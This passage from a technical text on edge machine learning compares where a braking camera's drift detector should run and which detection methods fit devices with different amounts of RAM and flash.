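Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks*, compare analysing data locally, which uses energy, memory and processing power, with sending it, which uses radio energy and bandwidth and adds a delay. The next table applies this comparison to the braking camera. The third row assumes colour images of 96 by 96 pixels, the size that Marinova and colleagues used.

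| Design | Data sent | Added delay | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the car | none | none | Detection continues |
| Every feature vector to a server | 0.33 megabits a second | network delay | Detection stops |
| 15 of every 64 images to a server | 1.0 megabits a second | up to 3.2 seconds plus network delay | Detection stops |
| An 8 KB summary every minute | 0.001 megabits a second | up to a minute plus network delay | Detection pauses, but the summary keeps updating |

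The braking function's detector for sudden changes has to be in the car, because the link may fail in the same storm or tunnel that makes the images unfamiliar. The last design suits slow changes such as a fogging lens. A server could also compare summaries from many cars, which would help engineers tell a dirty lens on one car from fog across a city.

### Which methods fit which memory

Memory determines which of the methods described so far a device can run. Flash can also be too small, since 500 random frequencies take up 1.02 MB and the board used by Angioli and colleagues has half that much flash. Rounding the frequencies to 8 bits would reduce them to 256 KB and should do little harm, because the reference and new images would use the same rounded frequencies.

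The figures in the table are for the braking camera's 512 features unless another number is listed. In the first three rows, another chip has to run the image network and pass on the features or a score. The sizes include the detector's stored data but not the program or its temporary working memory.

| RAM | Methods that fit |
|---|---|
| 8 KB | A CUSUM or the dynamic grid on one score per frame (less than 0.5 KB); one running average of the features (2 KB) |
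| 96 to 264 KB | NEWMA's two averages (8 KB); Mahalanobis distance with 64 features (16 KB); Online RFF-MMD on the larger devices (120 KB). NEWMA with random features and Online RFF-MMD also need their frequencies in flash |
| About 1 MB | The dynamic grid on cosines and sines (464 KB, plus frequencies in flash); Mahalanobis distance with all 512 features (0.53 MB); MMDEW (0.8 MB) |
| 2 GB or more | The image network itself; a variational autoencoder (at least 28 MB); two one-hour windows of features (295 MB); SCOD on the full network (313 MB); 141 prototypes as raw images (325 MB) |
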